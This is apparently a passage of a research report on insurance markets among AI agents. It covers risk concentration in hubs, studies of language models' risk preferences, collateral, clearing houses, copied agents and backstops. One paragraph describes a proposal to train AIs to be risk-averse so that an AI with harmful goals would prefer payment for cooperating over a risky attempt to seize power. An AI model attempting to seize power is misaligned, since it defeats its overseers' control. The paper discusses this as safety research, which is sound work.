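An insurer differs from the borrowers in most of these models because it owes money only to customers who have suffered a loss. The hub described earlier has 1,000 clients and $20,000 to pay claims. In a bad year, 370 clients each claim $100 and receive $54. The other 630, who have no claims, lose only their cover.

Whether this starts a cascade depends on how much the 370 claimants hold in reserve. If each needs the full $100 to pay its debts but has another $50 in reserve, it can make up the missing $46 and none of them fails. If each has only $20 in reserve, all 370 fail, and together they leave about $9,600 of their own debts unpaid. The cascade probably ends there if they owe that money to a bank or a large supplier, but it can continue if they owe it to other agents with equally small reserves.

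A hub that insured debts would be more dangerous than one that insured shipments. Suppose the same 1,000 clients each hold $100 of one borrower's debt and insure it with the hub. If the borrower defaults and the debt becomes worthless, they all claim on the same day. The hub owes $100,000 but can pay only 20 cents on the dollar. The clients may also owe each other money and may all have planned to settle those debts with the insurance payment.

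The 630 clients without claims could still be harmed by losing their cover. The Insured Agents proposal lets users refuse to hire an uninsured agent, so if the hub insured most of the market and no other insurer could quickly replace it, healthy agents might lose business and be unable to pay their debts. The standard models of default omit this effect because they include only the money that a failed institution already owes.

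How far the failure spread would also depend on how quickly customers received what was left. If the hub kept its money in stablecoins and a program divided it among claimants within minutes, customers would get roughly the payments that Eisenberg and Noe calculate. If a court had to decide who owned the wallet, customers might get nothing for months, and agents that pay their suppliers every few minutes could not wait that long.

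Human owners could stop a cascade by putting more money into their agents' wallets. An owner who can easily afford the missing $46 might do so to keep a useful agent running, but limited liability would allow the owner to refuse. Even a willing owner might pay too late if other agents were programmed to cancel their contracts as soon as a payment failed.

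## Whether AI agents differ enough in their attitudes to risk

A hub can start a cascade only if a lot of risk has collected there. Under the sharing formula, this happens when a few agents are much more risk-tolerant than the rest.

Most AI agents run on language models, and researchers have begun to test how these models choose between safe and risky options. Their evidence comes from surveys, hypothetical gambles, investment choices and poker, and none of it from insurance contracts.

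### Surveys, gambles and advice

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared 547 people with 54 models that six developers released between January 2025 and July 2026. It used three kinds of test. Surveys asked, for example, how likely the model would be to take a skydiving class. Lottery questions offered a choice between a guaranteed sum and a chance of a larger one. The third kind used dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to start a new career, and another AI model judged which replies gave the riskier advice.

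The researchers kept the 29 models that could do the necessary calculations and gave consistent answers. A model's survey score predicted how risky its advice would be, but its lottery choices did not. Similarly, people's survey answers predicted whether they preferred riskier advice, but their lottery choices did not.

Lottery questions resemble insurance most closely, but a model's answers to them did little to predict how it handled other risky decisions. This makes it harder to predict how an insurance market would behave. In one example from Fish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 preferred a certain $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average, even though it had one of the highest survey scores. Grok 4.20, which had the highest, took the gamble.

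The models also varied less than people. On the main survey's seven-point scale, the standard deviation was 0.31 among models and 0.72 among people. In lotteries with a $10 prize, the spread among models was a tenth of that among people, though mistakes may explain some of the human spread. The most common score was that of an agent that maximises its average payoff. Many models seem to treat a small gamble as a maths problem with a correct answer.

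At stakes of a few dollars, many agents may therefore be nearly risk neutral, so differences in their risk tolerance would hardly affect who held the risk.

Clearer differences appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more. Fish and colleagues used five such lotteries, with prizes of up to $1 billion. On average, the models valued these lotteries at 32% less than their average payoff. The discount ranged from 5% for Grok 4.3 to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

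These figures may overstate how cautious an insurer agent would be, because the question came from a user who wanted advice on a single offer. Claude Opus 5 explained its choice partly by saying that the user could not repeat the gamble often enough for the average to matter, which is not true of an insurer that sells thousands of policies.

### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and made them answer with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. The researchers then found the value of β that best explained each model's choices, assuming that it valued a portfolio at

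V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A higher β means more risk aversion. β differs from the α of a CARA agent because it comes from a different utility function and applies to percentages instead of dollars.

All twelve models were risk averse, but their β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114, an almost fourfold difference. That is enough to change some decisions. For example, the formula predicts that the most risk-tolerant model would prefer a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25% to one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, while the most cautious model would prefer the 5% portfolio.

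The wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios to Llama 3.1 8B in a more compact format, its β fell by a factor of about 60, from 0.0091 to 0.0002. That estimate is uncertain because the model responded only weakly to the numbers under either wording. Other models were steadier. Gemma 4's β, for example, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings. The researchers varied the wording only for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

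The order of the options mattered too. When two portfolios were about equally attractive, position alone decided 42% of the open-weight models' choices. The figure was 14% when one portfolio offered a higher return for more risk, and zero when one was better in both respects. Most of these models favoured the first option. A buyer agent with this habit might choose whichever of several similar insurers was listed first. If a popular directory always listed the same insurer first, that insurer could become a hub without being unusually risk-tolerant.

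The models gave these answers without reasoning first, and some of them, such as GPT-4o, are old. When four of the open-weight models reasoned before answering, the ratio of the highest β to the lowest fell from 3.7 to 2.5. More reasoning may make agents' attitudes to risk more alike, but four small models are weak evidence for that.

### Six models at a poker table

Poker tests how models take risks when they make repeated decisions against opponents. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players can bet everything they have. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands. The main measure was how often a model voluntarily put chips into the pot in the first round of betting.

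At tables with six copies of the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro each entered about 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. The differences between models were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model.

The researchers then put all six models at one table. GPT-5.4 entered significantly more hands than before and Gemini significantly fewer, while the other four did not change significantly. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%, compared with about 17% each at tables of their own copies. If insurer agents reacted to each other in the same way, a bold one would take on even more risk when its competitors were cautious.

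That comparison has limits. A model may enter many hands as a matter of strategy rather than risk tolerance, and a player can win many small pots and still lose money overall. The prompt also described the game as a research simulation without real money.

Rong and colleagues also cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the others kept theirs. Most models then entered fewer hands, though Gemini hardly changed. This resembles the behaviour of human sellers of credit protection, who became less willing to bear risk after losing money. It does not fit the behaviour of a CARA agent, whose appetite for a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. But a small stack also changes the best way to play poker, so the models may have been adjusting their strategy rather than their attitude to risk.

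### How an owner's instructions can override the default

All these tests measure what a model does by default, when its instructions leave the choice open. An owner can give more specific instructions. An agent told to maximise average profit should act risk neutral, while one told never to risk more than $500 should refuse many policies, even if both run on the same model.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models can follow such instructions. They wrote several descriptions of a risk-averse character, each specifying CARA with α = 0.01. They gave these descriptions to two Qwen models and two Gemma models in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before any task. The four models behaved differently by default, but with the description they all chose the CARA agent's preferred option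 at similar rates.

The measured defaults may therefore be a poor guide to a real market. Owners with different goals could make agents built on the same model very different. Agents could also end up almost identical despite running on different models, for example if most owners copied the same template for an insurer agent.

### Whether training can set a risk attitude

An instruction works only while it remains in the model's input, but training can make the attitude to risk more permanent. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On portfolios not seen in training, the measured values were about 0.00009 and 0.0046. The two versions differed by a factor of about 52, far more than any two of the twelve models did by default.

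It is harder to make an attitude hold when the stakes change. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes and then tested it at astronomically high ones. Before training, it chose the safe option 2% of the time. The result afterwards depended on the method:

| Method | Choice of the safe option at astronomical stakes |
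|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Training on worked examples of the right choice | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models, but do not consider the training consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. An insurer that is careful with $100 policies might therefore not be careful with a contract large enough to ruin it.

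Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach models a general character instead of correct answers to gambles. They trained each model to respond as it would with a risk-averse description in its prompt, using 960 open-ended situations from areas such as personal finance and grant-making. On the standard gambles, this worked much better for the Gemma models than for the Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. With methods that trained directly on gambles, the same models chose correctly only 46% to 57% of the time.

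Training a model to be cautious is easier than giving it an exact degree of caution. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble designed to be a close call for an agent with α = 0.01. An insurer with this fault would charge more than its owner intended and lose business to competitors. All four models also developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards. An insurer with that preference might give too much weight to today's premiums relative to future claims, although the study did not test this.

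Owners might also be able to adjust an agent's attitude to risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose sensitivity to risk users can set as it runs, without retraining it. If the method also worked for gambles over money, an owner could change an insurer agent's risk tolerance from one contract to the next, and buyers could infer little about its current attitude from its past behaviour.

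### The proposal to make AIs risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that developers should train AIs towards CARA as a safety measure, because an AI with harmful goals might then prefer a small but likely payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize power. If developers did this, it could also affect who bears risk in a market of agents. Thornley also co-authored both the Zhang and Dhoot studies.

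The main example in the proposal is an AI with α = 0.01, which would take $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100. Forethought expects AIs like this to be extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets. They would probably buy much more insurance than they sold.

But the proposal allows a very wide range of attitudes to risk. An AI with α = 0.000001 would also be risk averse enough for Forethought's purpose, though it would require much larger payments. It is almost risk neutral for everyday sums, and is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. Two developers could both follow the proposal and produce agents whose risk tolerances differ by a factor of 10,000.

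Owners could also undo the effect through how they pay their agents. Forethought points out that hedge funds design traders' pay so that cautious people take more risk with the fund's money, and suggests that owners could do the same with AIs. Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 manages a deal that could earn its owner up to $1,000. The owner pays it nothing if the deal earns nothing, $28.77 if it earns $500, and $69.31 if it earns $1,000. The agent values a certain $28.77 the same as a 50% chance of $69.31, so it is indifferent between earning its owner $500 for certain and taking a 50% chance of earning $1,000.

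The agent is still risk averse about its own pay but acts as if it were risk neutral about the owner's money. If agents valued their pay this way, a market in which every agent had α = 0.01 could still contain risk-neutral insurers.

### How much risk the most tolerant agent would hold

The shares below are inferences from the sharing formula, not experimental results. They depend on agents following the formula, agreeing on the probabilities and being able to pay what they owe.

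| Agents in the market | Share of the risk held by the most tolerant agent |
|---|---|
| One with α = 0.000001 and one with α = 0.01 | 99.99% |
| One with α = 0.000001 and 10,000 with α = 0.01 | 50% |
| The two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B | 98% |
| The most and least tolerant of the twelve portfolio models | 79% |
| One agent for each of the twelve portfolio models | 13% |
| One agent for each of the 29 models in the lottery tests | 16% |

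The first two rows use the values of α from the Forethought proposal. The agent with α = 0.000001, which is the hub, has a risk tolerance of $1,000,000, and a more cautious agent with α = 0.01 has a risk tolerance of $100. With one of each, the hub holds about 99.99% of the risk. Ten thousand of the cautious agents have a combined tolerance of $1,000,000, so together they hold half the risk, or 0.005% each. Many cautious agents can therefore take a lot of risk away from the hub, but the hub in this example still holds 10,000 times as much as any other participant.

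The rows based on portfolio choices are rougher estimates. They treat a model with half the β as having twice the tolerance, which is reasonable for small risks if every agent manages the same amount of money. The last row assumes that each model's average discount on the five large lotteries applies to a 50% chance of $1,000. If so, the three most tolerant models would together hold about 40% of the risk.

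In a market with one agent per model, the default differences between current models would therefore produce some concentration of risk, but not a dominant hub. If many agents used the most risk-tolerant model, they would divide its larger share of the risk among themselves. They would also share its mistakes, so spreading the risk among them would offer less protection than it appeared to. Owners could create much larger differences through training, as the two versions of Llama show.

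Differences in capital might matter more than differences between models. The portfolio tests measure attitudes to percentage returns. If two agents have the same attitude to percentage returns, but one manages $1 million and the other $10,000, the agent with $1 million can tolerate 100 times as much risk in dollars. It would hold 99% of any risk the two shared, even if both ran on the same model.

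Small differences in attitude can also have a large effect if agents cannot split policies. Forethought notes that a CARA agent's choices do not depend on independent risks it already bears. A CARA insurer would therefore charge no more for its thousandth policy than for its first if the losses were independent.

Suppose one seller has α = 0.01 and another is 3.7 times as tolerant, about the widest gap among the twelve portfolio models. For a 10% chance of a $100 loss, the first needs a premium of at least $15.86 and the second at least $11.31. If each buyer must choose one seller based only on price, the second can win every policy, rather than just 79% of the risk.

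Correlated losses would limit this effect, because each new policy would add more risk than the last and the tolerant seller would have to raise its price. Letting several insurers share a policy would also bring the market closer to the formula. The measured differences are therefore too small to produce a dominant hub through efficient sharing alone, but they could be large enough to produce one in a market of small, indivisible policies.

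### How to test the prediction directly

None of these studies let agents sell risks to each other and then measured who held them. Neither did FRAIL, which tested whether agents withdraw their money together. The evidence therefore covers AI agents' attitudes to risk, but not the market those attitudes would create.

A direct test would measure each agent's risk tolerance with gambles of the same size as the losses it would later insure. Researchers would then give the agents different losses, let them trade contracts, and compare the final holdings with the shares that the formula predicts. They would also need a market of identical agents with identical capital. If a hub formed there too, differences in tolerance could not be its cause.

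The experiment would also have to vary how much the sellers could lose, because limited liability can lower a seller's price just as real risk tolerance does.

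## Whether collateral, clearing houses and exposure limits can make hubs safe

A seller with little to lose can undercut sound insurers because its customers bear part of the loss. Regulators or trading platforms could remove this advantage by making sellers lock up money, hold capital or limit how much they sell. These rules also have costs, and a strict enough one would cancel the gains from moving risk to the agents most willing to bear it.

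Most of the evidence comes from human markets and crypto exchanges, where software enforces the rules. The closest test for AI agents is a simulation whose agents follow fixed formulas instead of running on language models.

### What full collateral costs

The simplest safeguard is to lock up the whole payout. If an insurer sells a $100 policy and puts $100 where only a valid claim can release it, the buyer no longer depends on the insurer's finances. Limited liability also no longer lowers the price, because the owner can now lose the full $100.

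The cost of collateral depends mainly on how long the money stays locked up. In the freight example, the seller needs at least $10.46 and the buyer will pay at most $15.86. If locking up $100 for a year costs the seller $5 in lost earnings, the seller's lowest price rises to $15.46 and almost all the gain from trade disappears. If it costs $6, there is no trade. But if the shipment takes a month, the cost at the $5 rate is about 42 cents. Full collateral could therefore work well for short contracts between agents and badly for year-long ones.

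Requiring full collateral also removes the benefit of pooling. An insurer with 1,000 independent policies would have to lock up $100,000, even though it expects to pay only about $10,000 a year.

A platform can accept less collateral if it knows whom to pursue for losses the collateral doesn't cover. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes this trade-off on crypto exchanges. Some centralised exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral. Early decentralised exchanges, which did not know who their traders were, could offer little more than five times. An anonymous insurer agent would likewise have to post more collateral than an identifiable one.

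### How margin calls drain cash

Contracts with a market price usually need less than full collateral. The seller posts initial margin, a deposit against future losses, and then pays variation margin whenever a change in the contract's price causes the seller a loss.

Suppose an agent has insured 100 loans, and the value of each contract changes by about $2 on a typical day. The platform wants enough initial margin to cover 99% of two-day losses. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2, this takes

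2.33 × $2 × √2 = $6.59

per contract, or $659 in total. In a crisis the daily changes triple, and so does the margin, to $1,977. An agent that started with $1,500 is now $477 short, even if no borrower has defaulted and it has not yet paid anything for the fall in its contracts' value.

The agent then has to buy its way out of some contracts. This raises the price of protection, so other sellers owe more variation margin and have to buy too. Economists call this a margin spiral. If each dollar of forced buying causes another g dollars, the first dollar leads to 1/(1 − g) dollars of buying in total, which is $2 if g is 0.5 and $10 if g is 0.9. AIG's collateral calls drained its cash in a similar way.

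Much safer assets can have the same weakness. BIS's *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (2025) warns about hedge funds that borrow heavily to buy US government bonds while selling futures on them. A sudden rise in margins could force them to unwind these trades and put pressure on the bond market.

A platform could avoid the sudden margin call by charging the crisis margin of $1,977 at all times. Sellers would then lock up three times as much money in ordinary years and sell less protection. Giving sellers more time to pay would also help, but their customers would be unprotected until the money arrived.

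### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China. Bitcoin fell by more than 12%, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025). Crypto exchanges then closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, about $7 billion of it within an hour, affecting more than 1.6 million traders, according to CoinGlass data reported in PYMNTS's *Tariff Threat Triggers Record $19 Billion in Crypto Liquidations*. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, so the traders' own losses were much smaller.

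Most of the trading on these exchanges is in perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no end date. Chitra explains that the exchange protects itself by closing a losing position before the collateral runs out. For example, a trader might post $1,000 of collateral to bet $10,000 that a price will rise. If the price falls 9%, the exchange closes the position while $100 of the collateral is left. But if the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200 and someone has to cover the missing $200.

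An insurance fund normally covers such losses. On 10 October the losses exhausted these funds, and several exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who are winning. Most exchanges start with the traders whose profit multiplied by leverage is highest. Hyperliquid, the best-documented case, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes.

Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, but it can hurt a customer who was using the exchange for protection. Suppose an agent owns $10,000 of a coin and has bet the same amount that its price will fall, so the two positions cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, the agent keeps the profit so far but has no protection against the rest of the fall. An insurer with a similar rule could cancel policies when customers most needed them.

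The rule can also take more profit from winning traders than is needed to cover the shortfall. Chitra estimates that the excess at Hyperliquid was between $45.0 million and $51.7 million. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, were among those hit. Jaupi, in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*, reports that the exchange BitMEX believes this damaged the firms other traders relied on for liquidity.

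Before a collapse, prices can take longer to recover from small disturbances. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) found this slowdown before the tariff crash of April 2025 but not before the October crash, so it would have been hard to raise margins in time for that one.

The collateral did seem to stop the losses from spreading to lenders. Galaxy's *State of Crypto Leverage Q4 2025* finds few visible signs of stress at centralised crypto lenders afterwards and partly credits better collateral. Galaxy is a crypto firm, so it has an interest in this conclusion. October 2025 is good evidence both that automatic collateral rules can keep a hub running and that they may do so at its customers' expense.

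### How a clearing house absorbs a default

A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees both sides of a trade. If agent A insures agent B through one, A owes the clearing house and the clearing house owes B. When A defaults, the clearing house typically covers the loss in this order:

1. A's margin.
2. A's contribution to a shared default fund.
3. A limited amount of the clearing house's own capital.
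4. The other members' contributions to the default fund.
5. Further payments from the members, up to a limit.

If all this is not enough, some clearing houses can reduce what they pay to members whose contracts have gained value. This resembles auto-deleveraging, but Chitra notes that only a clearing house's members bear these losses, whereas even small traders can bear them on a crypto exchange.

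When a member of a clearing house defaults, the outcome can vary widely. Lehman Brothers had interest rate swaps covering about $9 trillion at the London clearing house LCH when it failed in September 2008. LCH hedged the positions and auctioned them to other members within about three weeks. It used roughly a third of Lehman's margin, and no other member lost money.

In September 2018 a single Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that the gap between German and Nordic electricity prices would narrow, but it widened sharply. The loss exceeded his margin and default fund contribution by €114 million. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the other members' contributions covered the remaining €107 million, about two-thirds of the fund.

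Lehman's position was much larger than Aas's, but many dealers could trade the same swaps. Aas had a large position in a small market, where few firms could take it over. A hub that insures AI agents would probably be in a situation more like Aas's. In the three-insurer pool, the large insurer collected 94.4 for its 80% share. If it defaulted before any losses occurred, the other two would charge about 152 to take over that share. The clearing house would therefore need about 58 of margin to replace the hub, in addition to margin for any claims already due.

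A clearing house would not have prevented AIG's failure. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, pointed out that clearing houses can handle only standard contracts. Most of AIG's swaps were not standard and "would never have been cleared", according to Stanford GSB (2009). Insurance policies written for one agent's particular job would also be too specialized to clear.

### When a clearing house reduces exposure

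A clearing house can also reduce the amounts that members owe each other by netting their debts. If A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes A $100, a clearing house can cancel all three debts. It could have cancelled many of the circular claims in the London reinsurance spiral in the same way.

But clearing can also break up netting that already exists. Suppose A owes B $100 on loan insurance and B owes A $100 on shipping insurance. The two debts net to zero. If the loan insurance moves to a clearing house, A owes the clearing house $100 and B still owes A $100. If B then defaults, A takes a loss that netting would have prevented.

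Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, work out which effect is larger. In the simplest version of their model, N agents all trade with each other in K kinds of contract. The value of each kind between two agents is an independent normal amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If two agents net everything, the balance between them has a standard deviation of σ√K. An agent is exposed only when the balance is in its favour, so its average exposure to each partner is σ√K/√(2π), and to all its partners

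(N − 1) · σ√K / √(2π).

If one kind of contract moves to a clearing house, K − 1 kinds remain between each pair. The agent also has a single netted balance with the clearing house, so its average exposure becomes

[(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1)] · σ / √(2π).

This is lower only if K is less than N²/(4(N − 1)). With 10 agents, the limit is about 2.8, so clearing one kind of contract helps only if the agents trade no more than two kinds. The figures below assume 10 agents, five kinds of contract and σ = $100:

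| Arrangement | Average exposure per agent |
|---|---|
| No clearing house | $803 |
| One kind of contract cleared | $838 |
| Five clearing houses, one for each kind | $598 |
| One clearing house for all five kinds | $268 |

Duffie and Zhu prove that separate clearing houses always leave more exposure than a single one that clears the same contracts. But a single clearing house is also the most concentrated arrangement, because every agent in the market depends on it. A clearing house is a hub, and it is safer than an ordinary insurer only if its margins and default fund are large enough.

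Under the formula, clearing is more likely to help in a large market of AI agents. If 1,000 agents all trade with each other, clearing one kind of contract helps as long as they trade no more than 250 kinds. But agents that buy from a hub do not all trade with each other. Garratt and Zimmerman extend the model to other networks in *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* They find that a clearing house is unlikely to help when the network relies on a few key participants, according to FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*.

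A market with one hub and 100 clients shows why. Each client trades five kinds of contract, only with the hub. Clearing one kind raises a client's average exposure from $89 to $120, because the client can no longer net that kind against the other four. The hub's own exposure falls from about $8,920 to $8,380, because it can net the cleared contracts across clients. Total exposure rises by 14%.

Netting matters even less for plain insurance. A client that only buys cover has nothing to offset against its claim, so a clearing house would protect it mainly through margin and the default fund.

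### What capital rules and exposure limits would cost

A capital requirement makes an insurer keep enough of its owners' money to pay claims in a bad year, but doesn't tie that money to individual policies. If a regulator wants every insurer in the three-insurer pool to survive 199 years out of 200, each must be able to pay its share of a total loss of about $255,000. The large insurer, with 80% of the pool, would owe about $204,000. It collects $94,000 in premiums, so it needs about $109,000 in capital.

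If it has only 60, it must sell less. Its share falls to about 53% and the premium for the pool rises from 118 to 142, assuming clients buy full cover at any price. The group's cost of bearing the risk rises from 9 to 13. The two smaller insurers must also have enough capital, about 39 and 13, to cover their larger shares.

An exposure limit caps an insurer's share directly. It is easier to check, but it ignores how much capital the insurer has:

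| Largest share allowed | Premium for the pool | Group's cost of bearing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 118 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 145 | 14.1 |
| One third | 220 | 27.9 |

A strict cap is expensive and adds little safety if all three insurers have plenty of capital. The capital requirement is better targeted because it would not restrict a well-funded hub.

Limits can also apply to how much a buyer relies on any one insurer. International banking rules generally keep a bank's exposure to any one counterparty, or group of connected ones, within 25% of its core capital. A limit on buyers could stop the cascade in the four-buyer example, where each buyer has 8, owes 20 and is owed 25 by a hub. If a court froze the hub's money, all four would fail. If each buyer had to split its cover equally between two insurers, it would still receive 12.5 if one insurer's money were frozen. With its own 8,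 it would have 20.5, just enough to pay the 20 it owes.

The buyer's exposure limit costs little, but to guard against mistakes that insurers share, it would have to cap exposure to each AI model as well as to each insurer.

### Agents that can be copied

These rules depend on the regulator knowing how many separate insurers there are. An owner can create a hundred copies of an agent in minutes and give each a different name. Ten copies that each hold 8% of the market would all pass a 10% limit, even though their owner would control 80%. A buyer could split its cover between two of them and still depend on the same owner.

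Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies this problem for operators, the firms that run insured agents. Suppose an insurer charges an operator a fee equal to the square of its exposure divided by 10,000. The fee on an exposure of $1,000 is $100. If the operator splits that exposure equally among ten agents, the fee is $1 per agent, or $10 in total. Chen proposes basing the fee on the combined exposure of everything under common control, so that the operator pays $100 however it divides the business.

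Chen proves that splitting then saves nothing. The proof assumes that the contract can identify all the agents an operator controls, including those run through related firms. Identifying them is the hardest part in practice. A registry that tied every agent to a legally responsible person would make this possible, but an owner could still hide agents behind friends or shell companies.

Chen also considers an operator that insures a reliable model and then runs a worse one. The charges in the proposed contract leave the operator nothing to gain by misreporting. An insurer trying to limit its exposure to any one model would need something like this.

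Copying weakens locked collateral the least, because a program can check that $100 is set aside for a policy without knowing who the seller is. Unlocked capital is much weaker, since an owner could show the same $1,000 to ten platforms. For it to work as a safeguard, each platform would have to know about the owner's other promises, or a court would have to be able to seize the owner's other assets.

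Disclosing total positions would make it harder for sellers to hide their exposures and promise more than they have, but the disclosure must include private contracts. Buyers would have a reason to insist on registering their policies if registered policies were paid first when an insurer failed. Registration could reveal an agent's customers and strategy to competitors, so a regulator could keep the register confidential and publish only each seller's total.

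Lloyd's of London introduced a simpler kind of disclosure in 2019, when it began requiring its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. CSIS wants the same rule for AI losses, and expects that some insurers would respond by excluding them. The rule would show buyers which losses were not covered, but not whether an insurer could pay.

Being able to see traders' positions does not by itself prevent a crisis. Hyperliquid's records were public enough for researchers to reconstruct much of what happened on 10 October, yet its traders still had to sell at the same time.

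### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard applies several of these safeguards to individual jobs. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *Quantifying Trust* and test them in a simulation. For work such as making slides, the user's fee goes into escrow and is released only if the work passes a check. Some jobs also require the user to give the agent money, such as $10 to exchange into Canadian dollars, before anyone can check the result.

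For these jobs, an underwriter can offer cover. In the currency example, the user pays a premium of 20 cents and the agent doing the work posts $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the $10, the first $1 comes from its collateral and the underwriter pays the rest. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover.

The simulation has 5,000 jobs. The typical job puts about $55 at risk, and the average chance of failure is 15%. The underwriter charges

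premium = p(M − D)(1 + λ),

where p is its estimate of the chance of failure, M the money at risk and D the collateral. The loading λ is its safety margin. At λ = 0, the premium equals the average loss the underwriter expects to pay.

With accurate estimates and no loading, about 45% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended at −$1,412. With a loading of 10%, the underwriter ended at $3,419. With a loading of 100%, only about 13% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by only 24%.

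Hua and colleagues sensibly conclude that underwriters need a positive loading, but their simulation is weak evidence for it. An underwriter with accurate estimates and no loading breaks even on average, so whether it ends with a profit or a loss depends on luck, and they used only one fixed set of random numbers. A fairer test would repeat the simulation many times with different random numbers and count how often the underwriter ran out of money.

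The 61% is also too favourable because the simulation counts every covered loss as paid, even when the underwriter has no money left. This matters more when the underwriter misjudges the risk. In the most extreme case, it overlooked every danger and charged nothing, so 82% of users had cover and it ended at −$67,483. The greatest apparent reductions in users' losses, up to 91%, came when underwriters badly underestimated the risk and were therefore least able to pay claims.

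Failures in the simulation are independent, so it does not test what happens when a shared model fails. A modest loading may not be enough in that case. In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, sellers who charged a 20% loading could pay only 54 cents on the dollar in a bad year.

The standard could make users' claims easier to enforce, but it does not make the underwriter safe. It allows for a vault that holds the underwriter's reserves and pays claims automatically, but the vault is optional.

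### Mutual insurers and government backstops

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers and can ask them for more money after a bad year. Shipowners have insured each other this way since the 19th century. Suppose the 1,000 clients in the earlier example form a mutual that has the same $20,000. In a bad year it owes $37,000, so it needs another $17 from each member. If everyone pays, the mutual can meet all claims in full.

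Owners might abandon their agents instead of paying, so the mutual would have to collect the $17 in advance. It would then hold $37,000, far less than the $100,000 full collateral would require. This is probably the cheapest way to make cover reliable in the example. However, the mutual would still be a hub, and it would fail in a year worse than its members had planned for. Careful members would also pay for careless ones unless the mutual could tell them apart.

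*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer for catastrophes, whose members would be the developers of the most advanced AI models. A proposal in Lawfare goes further and would make these developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. This would give them a reason to monitor each other. It would also create new links between them, so a very large loss at one could weaken the others.

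Catastrophe bonds avoid those links. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors put up the money in advance, and a separate legal entity holds it as collateral. The developer pays the investors regularly, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. Because the protection is fully funded, it costs as much as full collateral, and it pays only for events that fit the definition.

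For losses too large for any of these, CSIS proposes a layered government backstop modelled on American nuclear insurance. It cites a sketch from an industry report in which private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool covers the next tens of billions, and the government pays only beyond that. CSIS prefers this to the American terrorism insurance programme, which the report criticises as a subsidy that encourages carelessness.

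The order of the layers matters because customers who expect a government rescue have less reason to avoid a weak insurer. Using the industry's money before the government's reduces this problem, especially if insurers that take more risk must pay more into the pool.

These backstops are for disasters that cost billions of dollars, and none would help the customers of an insurer agent that failed owing $37,000. A guarantee fund for small policies could help them, but it would have to limit its payouts per owner instead of per agent. Otherwise an owner could create a thousand insurers, keep the premiums in good years and leave the fund to pay the claims in bad ones.
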